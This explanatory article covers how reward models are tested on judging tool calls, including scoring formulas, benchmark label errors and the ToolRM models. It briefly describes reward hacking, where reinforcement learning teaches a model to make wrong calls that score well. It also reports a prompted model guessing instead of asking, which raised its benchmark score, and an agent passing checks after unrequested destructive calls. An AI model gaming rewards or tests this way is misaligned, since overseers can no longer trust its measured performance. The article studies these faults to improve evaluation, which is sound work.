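# How reward models are tested on tool calls, and what the tests miss

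## What does a reward model judge when the output is a tool call?

A large language model produces text. It cannot look up today's weather, read a customer's account or issue a refund on its own, so developers connect it to other software. They give the model a list of functions, usually known as tools, and the model can respond with a structured request to run one of them with given arguments. This request is a tool call, which many papers call a function call. The developer's program runs the function and passes the result back to the model, which then writes its answer or makes more calls.

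A reward model scores or compares a language model's outputs, so that developers can pick out the better ones or train the language model to produce more like them. Most existing reward models were trained on preferences between passages of ordinary prose. A tool call contains little prose and may be only a dozen words long, and one wrong digit can make it wrong. Since 2025, several research groups have therefore built benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with known answers) to measure how well reward models judge tool calls.

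### One request and four candidate outputs

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, uses a weather tool as one of its examples. The model receives a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the tool. In shortened form:

```
name:         get_weather
description:  Retrieves current weather for the given location.
parameters:   location   string, city and country
              units      string, "celsius" or "fahrenheit"
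required:     location, units
```

Suppose the developer supplies a second tool, get_forecast, which takes the same parameters and returns tomorrow's weather. A user asks for the current weather in San Francisco and New York, in Celsius. (NVIDIA's *Function Calling Evaluation* has a similar two-city request.) A model may respond with no call, one call or several, and this request requires two.

| Candidate | Calls | Fault |
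|---|---|---|
| A | get_weather("San Francisco, USA", "celsius") and get_weather("New York, USA", "celsius") | none |
| B | get_forecast("San Francisco, USA", "celsius") and get_forecast("New York, USA", "celsius") | wrong function |
| C | get_weather("San Francisco, USA", "celsius") and get_weather("New York, USA", "fahrenheit") | wrong argument value |
| D | get_weather("San Francisco, USA", "celsius") | missing call |

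If a benchmark treats candidate A as correct, A is the reference call. A reference call can also be a sequence of calls. If the benchmark pairs A with C, C is the rejected call. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including the user's messages, the model's messages, the calls and the results.

Candidates B, C and D all satisfy the schemas. The functions exist, every required argument is present, and every value has a permitted form. OpenAI's strict mode, which makes calls adhere to the schema, would allow all three.

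Real tool-call errors are often wrong values in well-formed calls. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025), a paper from IBM Research, includes a case in which the incorrect call sets a player count to 5 instead of 6. It also includes a sample input for its reward model in which a user asks about the diabetes risk of a person who is 5 ft 10 in tall. The schema requires the height as a whole number of inches, and the call gives 68 instead of 70. This mistake is only apparent after converting the user's figure to inches.

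A reward model has to judge a tool call against both the request and the available tools. It has to assess the choice of function, the argument values, and the number and order of calls. It also has to assess whether any call was appropriate, since sometimes no available tool can serve the request.

### Why a program cannot always do the marking

When the right call is known in advance, an ordinary program, called a rule-based verifier, can score the candidates. The verifier in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) pairs each predicted call with a reference call that has the same function name. Its strict variant gives 1.0 if every reference call matches in name and all arguments, and 0.0 otherwise. If the reference is "no call", any call scores 0.0. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark as the de facto standard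 test of tool calling. BFCL also uses a program to score calls, after parsing each one into a syntax tree.

Comparing a tool call with a reference call takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time, but it requires a reference. People who build a benchmark can write the references beforehand. A company that runs an assistant for its customers usually has only the request and some candidate calls, and if it had the reference call, it could run that instead of judging the candidates.

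Running the candidates doesn't always show which one is right. Candidate C returns two valid temperatures in different units, with no error message. Trial runs can also do harm. For example, one use OpenAI suggests for tools is issuing refunds for lost orders, and running 32 candidates could issue 32 refunds. A learned reward model can estimate whether a call is right before anything runs, using only the request and the schemas. Its error rate matters because the estimate can be wrong.

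### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model gives each output one number. Developers usually build one by replacing the last layer of a trained language model, which predicts the next piece of text, with a layer that produces a single value. Agarwal and colleagues built theirs this way. Their model takes as input the descriptions of the available functions, the conversation so far and the generated call.

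The training data consist of pairs in which one output carries the label "better". A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons turns scores into preferences:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here x is the input, y₁ and y₂ are two outputs, and r is the score, written r₁ for y₁ and r₂ for y₂. The left-hand side is the probability that y₁ is the better output. Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 0.50 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when y₁ leads by 1, and 0.95 when y₁ leads by 3. Training adjusts the model to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the output labelled better. This penalty is 0.69 for a tie, 0.05 when that output leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3.

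Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single score has no fixed meaning. Agarwal and colleagues add a small term to the training objective to keep scores centred on zero, but two calls that each score 2 on different requests still may not be equally good.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows how small the differences between scores can be. It used an existing reward model to score three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct explanation got 4.48. A copy with one word changed, so that it named the wrong physical phenomenon, got 4.47, and a longer version with the same mistake got 4.66. By the formula, the probability that the correct explanation is better is 0.502 against the altered copy and 0.455 against the longer wrong version.

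The usual benchmark measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the output labelled correct higher than the other. Guessing gives 50%, and the model also gets 50% on these two pairs, since it ranks one correctly and the other incorrectly. The measure ignores the size of the score difference, so the correct ranking by 0.01 counts as much as one by 5 would.

In a different procedure, best-of-n, a developer samples n outputs for one request and keeps the one that the reward model ranks highest. Given the three explanations as candidates, it picks the long wrong one. The correct output loses if the reward model ranks even one wrong output above it. A paragraph with one wrong word is fairly similar to a tool call with "fahrenheit" where "celsius" should be.

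### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates outputs in text and states a verdict. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, groups such judges under generative reward models and distinguishes pointwise scoring, which rates each output separately, from pairwise scoring, which compares two. Scalar models mostly work pointwise, while LLM judges can do either and can also choose among more than two outputs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tried two prompts on each judge, one asking for a rating of a single output and one asking for the best of four, and reported the better result.

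For tool calls, Agarwal and colleagues used a pairwise prompt containing the tool descriptions, the conversation and two candidate responses. The judge must check that the tools exist and are relevant, the calls come in a logical order, the parameter values suit the question, and nothing is missing or superfluous. It writes a short comparison and then picks A or B. The team randomised the order of the responses because judges sometimes favour whichever comes first.

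Unlike a bare score such as 4.47, a written comparison gives a person reasoning to inspect. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, adds that generative models perform better than scalar ones on unfamiliar data. But generative models are more expensive to run. The six judges in the IBM study had between 70 and 685 billion parameters, while the team's own scalar models had at most 14 billion. The pairwise prompt's output format also has no option for "neither", so a judge that receives candidates B and D from the weather example must still name a winner.

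Some reward models use tools themselves and are easy to confuse with reward models that judge tool use. In *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) built Themis, a reward model that can call a calculator, a search engine, a translator and other tools before it scores an ordinary answer to a question. On the team's own test set, Themis reached 93.3% accuracy, against 75.6% for a reward model built on the same language model without tools. The largest gain was on translation, from 33.7% to 90.9%. A calculator might help a reward model catch the 68-inch error, but Li and colleagues did not test that kind of judgement, and their figures don't measure how well Themis would rate another model's tool calls.

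### Finished outputs and separate steps

An assistant might look up an order, check the shop's refund rules and then issue a refund. An outcome reward model gives one score to the finished output, while a process reward model scores each step, so it can mark the lookup as right and the refund as wrong.

The argument for scoring steps is that a good result can come from a bad procedure. The 2026 survey makes this point about language models that reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. The refund assistant could likewise skip the rules and refund an order that happened to qualify. But scoring steps requires more labels. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), a process model needs a correctness label for every intermediate step, while an outcome model needs one only for the result. The same survey rates outcome models as easier to carry over to new subjects.

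In mathematics, the outcome is the final answer. Agarwal and colleagues, who chose the outcome approach, define the outcome for tool calls in terms of the sequence of calls. Their model scores the calls as written and does not receive the results of running them. An outcome model in this sense can therefore score a call that issues a refund without any information about whether the refund went through.

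### Three uses of the score

The most direct use of a reward model's score is selection. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model generate 32 candidates for each request and kept the one with the highest score, which is best-of-n with n = 32. Another use is data filtering. The same team scored 16,000 training examples for tool calling and trained a language model on the top 8,000. The remaining use is reinforcement learning, where the score is the reward and the training algorithm adjusts the language model towards outputs that score higher.

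Selection compares candidates for the same request, so only their order matters. Filtering compares examples from different requests, so the level of the score matters too, but Bradley-Terry training does not determine that level. Reinforcement learning trains the language model on the score over many rounds, so if some type of wrong call regularly scores well, the model will learn to make it more often. Wu lists this problem, known as reward hacking, among the drawbacks of learned reward models. Pairwise accuracy is closest to what selection requires, but it doesn't measure whether a correct call outscores all the other candidates at once.

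### The general benchmarks and what they left out

Public testing of reward models began with outputs other than tool calls. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the format that later work copied. Each prompt comes with a chosen output and a rejected output, and accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the chosen output higher. Liu and colleagues then made the pairs harder by having the same language model write both outputs and by varying length and formatting. When the wrong answer had the more attractive style, even leading reward models fell to 46.6% accuracy, below chance. Malik and colleagues collected mostly new prompts from real users and, in most of the test, put three wrong outputs beside each correct one. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on this test than on the original RewardBench.

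| Benchmark | Released | Subjects | Outputs per comparison | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | March 2024 | chat, difficult chat, safety, reasoning (mathematics and code) | 2 | 50% |
| RM-Bench | October 2024 | chat, safety, mathematics, code | 2 | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | June 2025 | factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus, ties | 4 in most subjects | 25% |

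Researchers still use these tests. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, reports results on both versions of RewardBench. None of the three tests has a section on tool calls. RewardBench's code questions come closest. They pair correct programs with faulty ones in six programming languages, but a reward model can do well on those pairs without matching a request to a list of tools or deciding that none fits.

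When Agarwal and colleagues published FC-RewardBench in September 2025, they wrote that they knew of no dedicated test for reward models on tool calling. The claim is best read as covering only calls to functions with a schema. Malik and colleagues had already listed reward benchmarks for web agents and for systems that retrieve documents, both of which involve tools in a loose sense, but they listed none for such calls.

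*ToolRM: Towards Agentic Tool-Use Reward Modeling* (2025), a separate project that soon followed under the same name, presents a different family of reward models and adapts IBM's benchmark, FC-RewardBench, to multi-turn conversations. Both benchmarks take their tasks from BFCL. FC-RewardBench also takes its correct calls from BFCL, and the calls it pairs with them are labeled "incorrect" because they don't match.

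## How is a tool call marked right or wrong?

Mistakes in a benchmark's labels cause errors in a reward model's measured accuracy. Most labels come from a program that compares a call, or its effect, with a reference. These programs differ in what they compare, so they can mark the same call differently.

An invented hotel tool shows the differences. The user is travelling alone and wants two nights at the Harbour Hotel from 3 May 2026.

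```
tool:        book_room(hotel, date, nights, guests)
optional:    guests, default 1

reference:   book_room(hotel="Harbour Hotel", date="2026-05-03", nights=2, guests=1)
prediction:  book_room(hotel="Harbour Hotel", date="2026-05-03", nights=2)
```

The prediction omits the number of guests. The hotel's software fills in 1, so both calls make the same booking.

### Matching the text of the call

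Exact match requires the same calls with the same arguments and values, so the prediction gets 0. Some programs are a little more lenient. The one in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* ignores capitalization and treats the text "2" as the number 2, but it would still count the missing argument as a mismatch.

BFCL allows more variation in its single-turn tasks. It keeps the answers in a separate folder called "possible_answer", as NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type* shows, and each answer lists the values that the checker accepts for each parameter. An empty string in the list means that the call can leave the parameter out. An answer for the hotel request might look like this:

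```
book_room
   hotel:    ["Harbour Hotel"]
   date:     ["2026-05-03", "3 May 2026"]
   nights:   [2]
   guests:   [1, ""]
```

According to the documentation of EvalScope, a benchmarking package, the checker parses a call, then compares parameter names, types and structure and checks that each value is in the list. The prediction passes with the answer above but would fail if the answer lacked the empty string after the 1, so the mark depends on whether the person who wrote the answer thought of the default.

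An LLM judge can apply similar rules. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, prompts a judge to grade calls strictly, in the style of BFCL. Its rubric fails a response that makes only two of three requested weather calls, and it requires every parameter in the reference. The hotel prediction would fail under that wording, regardless of the default.

### Two formulas for partial credit

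All-or-nothing marking treats a call with one wrong argument like a call to the wrong function. Partial credit separates them. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, used a partial-credit score to label the training pairs for the Qwen team's ToolRM, the later of the two projects with that name:

$$\hat{s} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the number of calls differs from the reference, or two predicted calls are identical} \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

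N is the number of reference calls, and sᵢ is the similarity between the i-th reference call's arguments and those of the most similar predicted call with the same function name. If no predicted call has that name, sᵢ is 0. Similarity is the number of parameters with identical values in both calls, divided by the number of parameters that appear in either call, counting each parameter once. String comparisons ignore case. If neither the reference nor the response contains any calls, the response scores 1.

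In the hotel example, three of the four parameters match, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75.

*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* trains language models on a reward that adds up separate credits for format, names and arguments.

$$R = \max\bigl(0,\; 0.2F + 0.3M + 0.5A - 0.1\max(0,\, p - g)\bigr)$$

F is 1 if the program can parse the output. Otherwise, F and the whole reward are 0. M is the share of reference calls that the program can pair with a predicted call of the same name, using each predicted call only once. A is the average argument score over those pairs. Each pair's score is the share of reference arguments that have the right value in the predicted call, multiplied by max(0, 1 − 0.25k), where k is the number of predicted arguments that are not in the reference call. If the reference call has no arguments, the score is 1 when the predicted call has none and 0.5 otherwise. If the number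 of predicted calls, p, exceeds the number of reference calls, g, the last term subtracts 0.1 for each extra call. A separate rule covers requests that need no call.

The hotel prediction has a valid format, the right name and three of four arguments, so R = 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875.

The formulas disagree more on the four weather candidates from the previous section, where the user wanted Celsius temperatures for San Francisco and New York:

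| Candidate | Fault | Qwen team's score | SFT-or-RL reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1 | 1 |
| B | wrong function | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | New York in Fahrenheit | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| D | no call for New York | 0 | 0.85 |

Candidate D gets nothing under the first formula because it has one call instead of two. Under the second, it loses only half of the 0.3 for names. The argument average covers only the calls the program paired, so the missing city doesn't lower it.

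A more serious weakness of both formulas is that they give a harmless omission the same score as a booking for the wrong length of stay. If the hotel prediction had included the guest but asked for three nights instead of two, it would also have scored 0.75 and 0.875.

This affects the Qwen team's training data. The team had five language models respond to each request, scored the responses and paired those with different scores. The higher-scoring response in each pair became the preferred one, even if it contained an error. A hotel call that states the default would therefore beat an equally good call that leaves it out. The two calls that score 0.75 would never be paired, although one of them is right.

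To guard against faulty references, the team dropped every request on which no response scored 1, because the request or the reference answer was probably at fault. It also dropped requests on which every response scored 1, since these leave nothing to compare. But if one response matched the reference, the request stayed in, and a valid alternative that didn't match was still marked wrong.

### Checking what the calls did

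A state check runs the calls and compares their effects. BFCL uses one for its multi-turn tasks, in which a scripted user makes several requests and the model makes calls on simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the code of the checker. For each turn, it works as follows:

1. It runs the model's calls on one copy of the service and the reference calls on another. Both copies start the task in the same state.
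2. It compares the two copies' public attributes, which must be equal.
3. It checks that every result returned by the reference calls also appears among the model's results so far, in any order.
4. If the reference has a call on this turn and the model made none, the model fails.

A task fails if any of its turns fails. The hotel prediction would pass, since both copies would hold the same booking and return the same confirmation. The table compares it with three other responses to the same request. The extra lookup in the third row is a search for room prices.

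| Response | Exact match | BFCL's allowed values | Qwen team's score | SFT-or-RL reward | State check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| omits guests=1 | 0 | depends on the answer file | 0.75 | 0.875 | pass |
| nights=3 | 0 | fail | 0.75 | 0.875 | fail |
| correct call and an extra lookup | 0 | fail | 0 | 0.9 | pass |
| correct call made twice | 0 | fail | 0 | 0.9 | fail |

The state check is the only method here that separates the harmless responses from the harmful ones. But it doesn't penalize extra calls if the final state is right, so a model can delete a file, recreate it and still pass. It also skips private attributes, including the file system's current directory, so it misses a move to the wrong directory unless a later call exposes it. When Kovalenko and Redchych also counted unrequested destructive calls as failures, the score of the leading model among 11 open ones fell by 14.5 points,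 although the ranking hardly changed.

*Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on a system that routes tool-calling requests between language models, points out that an extra call can change the state and spoil a turn that the model had already solved.

Calls that change something affect this kind of marking far more than lookups do. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated airline passenger or shop customer and a program compares the final database with the expected one. Each additional mismatch in the number of database-changing calls cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the domain. For other calls, the figure was 1% to 19%. Part of this gap follows from the marking method, since a lookup doesn't change the database. But a wrong refund also usually does more damage than an unnecessary search, and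 both partial-credit formulas give them equal weight.

BFCL's state check handles a model's questions poorly. Two of BFCL's four multi-turn categories remove a function or value the model needs, and the benchmark defines the correct response as asking for it or explaining the problem. The reference for that turn contains no calls. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the checker skips such turns, so it treats a question and a guess the same. The developers once added a check for these turns but removed it eight days later. If the model asks another question on a later turn, where the reference has a call, it fails the task because the scripted user never answers.

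To test the consequences, Liu and Han added one line to gpt-5.4's input telling it to act without asking. On tasks with a missing value, the model then tried to change something on 22.8% of incomplete requests, up from 11.4%. Its official score on these tasks rose from 31.5% to 45.0%. A reward benchmark that took its labels from these scores could reward guesses.

### Human labels

People can recognise a valid call that is missing from the answer file, but reviewing calls takes them a long time. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts spent 89 hours reviewing 496 runs of tool-calling tasks, or almost 11 minutes per run.

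Many developers therefore let programs or language models write the first labels and have people correct them. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 safe and unsafe agent trajectories, was labelled this way. Two reviewers read each trajectory independently, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers changed only 5 of the labels that said whether a trajectory was safe, but 165 of the more detailed labels, which gave the source of the risk, the type of failure and the resulting harm.

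Human labels also depend on definitions. Kovalenko and Redchych had two people and two language models decide which of 49 state-changing functions were destructive, and the four agreed on 38. Only the language models counted overwriting a file as destructive.

### Right calls that differ from the reference

Valid calls can differ from the reference in several ways besides omitting a default, such as in their order. In one τ-bench task, the passenger wants to change a flight, put the booking in his own name and add three bags. The original answer listed only one sequence of calls, but Cuadron and colleagues found three orders that the airline's policy permits and added them all to the answer.

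Marking has to account for the order of calls, because an assistant should, for example, read the refund rules before it issues a refund. BFCL's multi-turn code contains a check on order, but the developers have disabled it. Calls made in the wrong order therefore fail only if the order changes the state or prevents a required result from appearing.

A checker can also reject a correct call because a value is written in a different format. "3 May 2026" and "2026-05-03" are the same date, but a program treats them as different unless someone has listed both or written a rule to convert them. *Switchcraft* documents correct calls that BFCL's single-turn checker rejected, and uses a patched version of the checker for its own tests. State checks can have the same problem when the value is stored in the state. Vaghasiya and colleagues found BFCL tasks that failed because of differences in punctuation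 or in fields irrelevant to the request.

Some requests have no single right answer. In τ-bench, a customer with two credit cards on file asks to pay with "the credit card", and the benchmark accepts only one of the cards. The best response may be to ask which card the customer means, but a test that paired two payment calls, one for each card, would still label one call right and the other wrong.

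### How often the answers are wrong

Vaghasiya and colleagues compared official marks with their experts' verdicts on four benchmarks. The experts disagreed with 40 of 200 marks (20.0%) on BFCL v4. On the retail part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, they disagreed with 11 of 112 (9.8%). In 8 of those 11 cases, the benchmark had marked a successful run as a failure.

In one of the 8, a passenger cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent made all five expected calls and correctly answered $708. The program still marked it wrong because it searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. (The audit mislabels this flight task as retail.) In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool, and the benchmark wrongly passed it because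 the expected database was also unchanged.

The 20.0% comes from a single model's runs, and the researchers who reported it are promoting their own benchmark. The figure also includes incorrect marks that can occur even when the reference answer is correct. Liu and Han instead counted faulty reference answers. They confirmed by hand that 31 of the 800 tasks in BFCL's multi-turn part had one, or 3.9%, though the true share could be higher. They published the list and excluded those tasks from their analysis.

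The airline part of τ-bench is worse. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agent benchmarks, lists known faults in the marking or description of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that such problems capped scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail ones. They also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones too vague.

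| Source | Benchmark | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaghasiya and colleagues | BFCL v4 | marks that experts rejected | 20.0% |
| Vaghasiya and colleagues | τ²-bench, retail | marks that experts rejected | 9.8% |
| Liu and Han | BFCL, multi-turn | answers confirmed as wrong | at least 3.9% |
| Princeton's leaderboard | τ-bench, airline | tasks with known faults | 48% |
| Cuadron and colleagues | τ-bench, airline | vague instructions | 62% |
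| Cuadron and colleagues | τ-bench, retail | vague instructions | 46% |

Several groups have since repaired τ-bench. Princeton's leaderboard offers a version with only the 26 sound airline tasks. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every task and released τ-Bench Verified. They corrected answers that broke the benchmark's own rules, such as one that gave a $150 certificate to a delayed passenger who hadn't changed or cancelled the flight. They also clarified instructions and listed all valid sequences of calls for tasks that had several. The 2026 version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, contains more than 75 task fixes, according to Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation software.

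The repairs changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 came last of three models with 45.3%, behind Qwen3-Thinking with 49.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 51.3%. On the verified tasks, GPT-5 came first with 78.9%, followed by Claude with 72.1% and Qwen3 with 58.5%. Clearer instructions also make tasks easier, so the wrong answers in the original tasks don't account for the whole increase in scores.

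### What a wrong label does to measured accuracy

Suppose a reward model prefers the better call in a share a of all pairs, and the benchmark has the labels the wrong way round in a share e. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

The first term covers pairs where the reward model and the label are both right, and the second covers pairs where both are wrong. With a = 0.95 and e = 0.10, the measured accuracy is 0.86. A perfect reward model would score 0.90. Wrong labels also narrow the gaps between models. A second model with a true accuracy of 0.90 would score 0.82, so the first model's true lead of five points would shrink to four.

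The reward model's errors may well be related to the label errors, however. A reward model trained on pairs labelled by a strict matching rule can learn to prefer whatever looks like the reference, including explicit defaults. If 10% of the benchmark's labels are wrong (e = 0.10), and such a model agrees with 90% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones, its measured accuracy is 89% but its true accuracy is 83%. A model that is right on 90% of all pairs, regardless of the label, has a measured accuracy of only 82%, so the benchmark would rank it seven points below the worse model.

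If both calls in a pair are valid, there is no right choice to measure. A reward model that picks at random will be marked right on about half of these pairs, and one that favors the same kinds of calls as whoever wrote the reference answers will be marked right on nearly all of them.

Reward benchmarks often take their rejected calls from those a checker failed, and the share of these that are actually right can be higher than the checker's overall error rate. Suppose a checker fails every wrong call and 10% of valid ones. If a language model produces 100 calls, of which 80 are valid, the checker fails 8 valid calls and 20 wrong ones, so 29% of the calls available as "rejected" are right. If 95 of the 100 calls were valid, the share would be about 66%. This way of collecting errors therefore becomes less reliable as language models improve, which makes it more important to recheck the pairs,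 as one benchmark of next steps does with three language models.

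## How well do reward models choose between a right and a wrong call?

Two benchmarks measure this directly. The first is IBM's FC-RewardBench. A month later, a team from the University of Macau, Alibaba's Qwen group and other institutions adapted it into TRBench-BFCL. Both consist of pairs of outputs, one of which is correct according to BFCL's answers. Each team tested its own ToolRM models on its own benchmark.

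On TRBench-BFCL, the same model can score above 90% on one group of pairs and about 40% on another. Some of this variation reflects what reward models can do, but much of it comes from where the wrong calls were found and how the benchmark scores LLM judges.

### The pairs in FC-RewardBench

FC-RewardBench has 1,500 pairs of a correct and an incorrect call, each from a different single-turn task in BFCL. The incorrect calls are failed attempts by language models, which IBM's researchers sorted into eight types of error. The most common are a wrong argument value (650 pairs) and a wrong function name (403). The other 447 pairs belong to six rarer types, such as a wrong number of calls or an argument of the wrong type.

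An ordinary program can catch some of these errors by checking each call against the schemas, without a reference call. It can reject a function name that isn't on the list, a missing required parameter, or text where the schema specifies a number. But it would accept all three faulty candidates in the weather example: the wrong function, the Fahrenheit value and the missing city.

The error counts allow a rough estimate of how accurate such a check could be. If it caught all 850 errors that aren't wrong values and guessed on the 650 that are, it would be right on 850 + 325 = 1,175 of the 1,500 pairs, or 78%. That estimate is generous because some of the 850 errors will satisfy the schemas, although the check will also catch a few wrong values. A reward model that scores 75% on this benchmark may therefore add little to a check that takes almost no compute.

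A reward model with a higher overall score can also be weak on one type of error. If a model scored 85% overall and got the other 850 pairs right, it would be right on only 425 of the 650 wrong-value pairs, or 65%. Developers most need a learned model for these pairs, so accuracy by error type is more informative than overall accuracy.

The difficulty of the pairs also depends on which language models made the mistakes. The Qwen team's paper puts the number of models at 25. IBM's own breakdown has 23 entries, and several of these are the same model run in two modes, once through its built-in tool-calling format and once through an ordinary prompt. One very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, supplied almost half of the wrong calls:

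| Source of the rejected call | Pairs | Share | Also generated IBM's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 687 | 45.8% | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 154 | 10.3% | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B | 135 | 9.0% | yes |
| Granite-20B-FunctionCalling | 112 | 7.5% | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64 | 4.3% | no |
| all others | 348 | 23.2% | no |

Accuracy on these pairs may overstate how well a reward model would check a strong assistant's calls. A model with half a billion parameters often makes crude mistakes, and a strong assistant's mistakes are mostly subtler.

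### IBM's ToolRM

IBM trained its scalar ToolRM models on pairs of correct and incorrect calls. The team used 11 open-weight language models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) to generate the data. In one published training example, the incorrect output lacks one of the required calls, and in another it lacks a parameter.

On FC-RewardBench, IBM compared its ToolRM models with eight existing reward models and six LLM judges. The 7-billion-parameter version beat all of them, including Llama-3.1-405B, a judge almost 60 times its size. The 1.5-billion-parameter version beat gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and came close to two much larger Llama 4 models.

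These results show that a small model can learn to judge calls better than much larger general models, at least for the kinds of error in this benchmark. But the comparison may favor ToolRM, as the last column of the table above suggests. Six of the 11 models that generated IBM's training data also produced rejected calls for the benchmark, and they account for 1,088 of the 1,500 pairs, or 73%. ToolRM had therefore trained on many mistakes by the same models, and its competitors had not. This isn't the same as training on the test questions, and ToolRM may well have learned something more general. A fairer comparison would report the scores on the other 412 pairs separately.

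### Harder pairs in TRBench-BFCL

Li and colleagues built TRBench-BFCL because, in their view, IBM's benchmark covers only single-turn tasks and its wrong calls are too easy for a strong reward model to spot. To make the wrong calls harder to spot, they took them from seven models that do well on BFCL: xLAM-2-70B, GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first version has 2,983 pairs from 1,397 tasks and covers 20 types of error.

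The pairs fall into nine groups, or splits, which follow BFCL's categories. Four contain tasks that BFCL's developers prepared, and they differ in whether the request comes with one tool or several and whether it needs one call or several. The weather request for San Francisco and New York, with two tools available, would belong to the split with several tools and several calls. Another four are divided the same way but contain requests and tools that BFCL's users submitted. The ninth contains multi-turn tasks.

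For single-turn tasks, the team formed the pairs in the same way as IBM.

In multi-turn tasks, BFCL's state check can show that a model failed but not which of its calls caused the failure, so Li and colleagues compared whole turns instead. They found the turn that went wrong and joined all of the model's calls from that turn into one rejected output. The correct output is the list of calls in BFCL's reference for the same turn.

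This avoids attributing the error to a single call, but it leaves out information that a reward model may need. Suppose a user asks an assistant to cancel her latest order. Both outputs first look up her orders, then one cancels order 8841 and the other cancels order 8814. The result of the lookup would show which number is right, but the outputs contain only the calls. Unless the number appears earlier in the conversation, the reward model has no basis for choosing between them.

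Labels are also less certain when stronger models generate the calls, because a larger share of the calls marked wrong tends to be valid. Qwen2.5-0.5B's mistakes may be easy to spot, but they are likely to be real. The two benchmarks therefore have opposite weaknesses, and a low score on TRBench-BFCL can come from difficult pairs, wrong labels or both.

### The Qwen team's ToolRM

The Qwen team's first ToolRM models were LLM judges that compare two responses. The team built their training data from seven public collections of tool-calling conversations, in four steps:

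1. It cut each conversation at every message from the assistant, so that each piece ended in a response that a model could try to reproduce.
2. It dropped responses whose calls didn't fit the schemas or led to an error.
3. It collected new responses from five language models and paired them by their partial-credit scores.
4. It chose 30,000 pairs, balancing the sources and the size of the score difference and favouring complex tasks.

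Complexity means the number of reference calls plus the number of their arguments, so a hotel booking with one call and four arguments would count as 5. Pairs chosen by balanced selection average 5.83, against 4.43 for randomly chosen pairs. Replacing balanced selection with random selection lowered the best model's accuracy on TRBench-BFCL by 4.6 percentage points. In tests with 10,000 to 40,000 pairs, accuracy peaked at 30,000 because the larger set included simpler tasks.

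The team had first trained a model to rate single responses, using the partial-credit scores as targets. It learned to reproduce the distribution of scores in the training set instead of analysing the calls, and it did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. The team then switched to a model that compared responses.

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each pair, the judge writes eight evaluations. An evaluation gets a reward of 1 if it names the response with the higher score, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in its group:

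$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Here rᵢ is the reward for the i-th evaluation and std is the standard deviation. A positive Aᵢ makes similar evaluations more likely, and a negative one less likely. If two of the eight evaluations are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the std is 0.43, so each right evaluation has an Aᵢ of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the judge learns nothing from the pair.

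No one had to write example evaluations for the judge to copy, but the prompt did list the kinds of error to penalise. Without that list, the trained judge's average output fell from 1,204 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) to 694, and its accuracy fell by 3.2 points.

In January 2026, the team revised the paper and gave it its current title, *ToolRM: Towards Agentic Tool-Use Reward Modeling*. The project now includes scalar models as well as judges, and its code trains the two kinds separately on the same 30,000 pairs. The version that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026 reports that training raised accuracy by up to 17.94%. The first version reported a gain of up to 14.28 percentage points.

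The team excluded BFCL's tasks from its training data and describes the benchmark as a test on unfamiliar material. But as with IBM's models, the training data and the benchmark share some sources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote responses for the training set and also supplied rejected calls for the benchmark.
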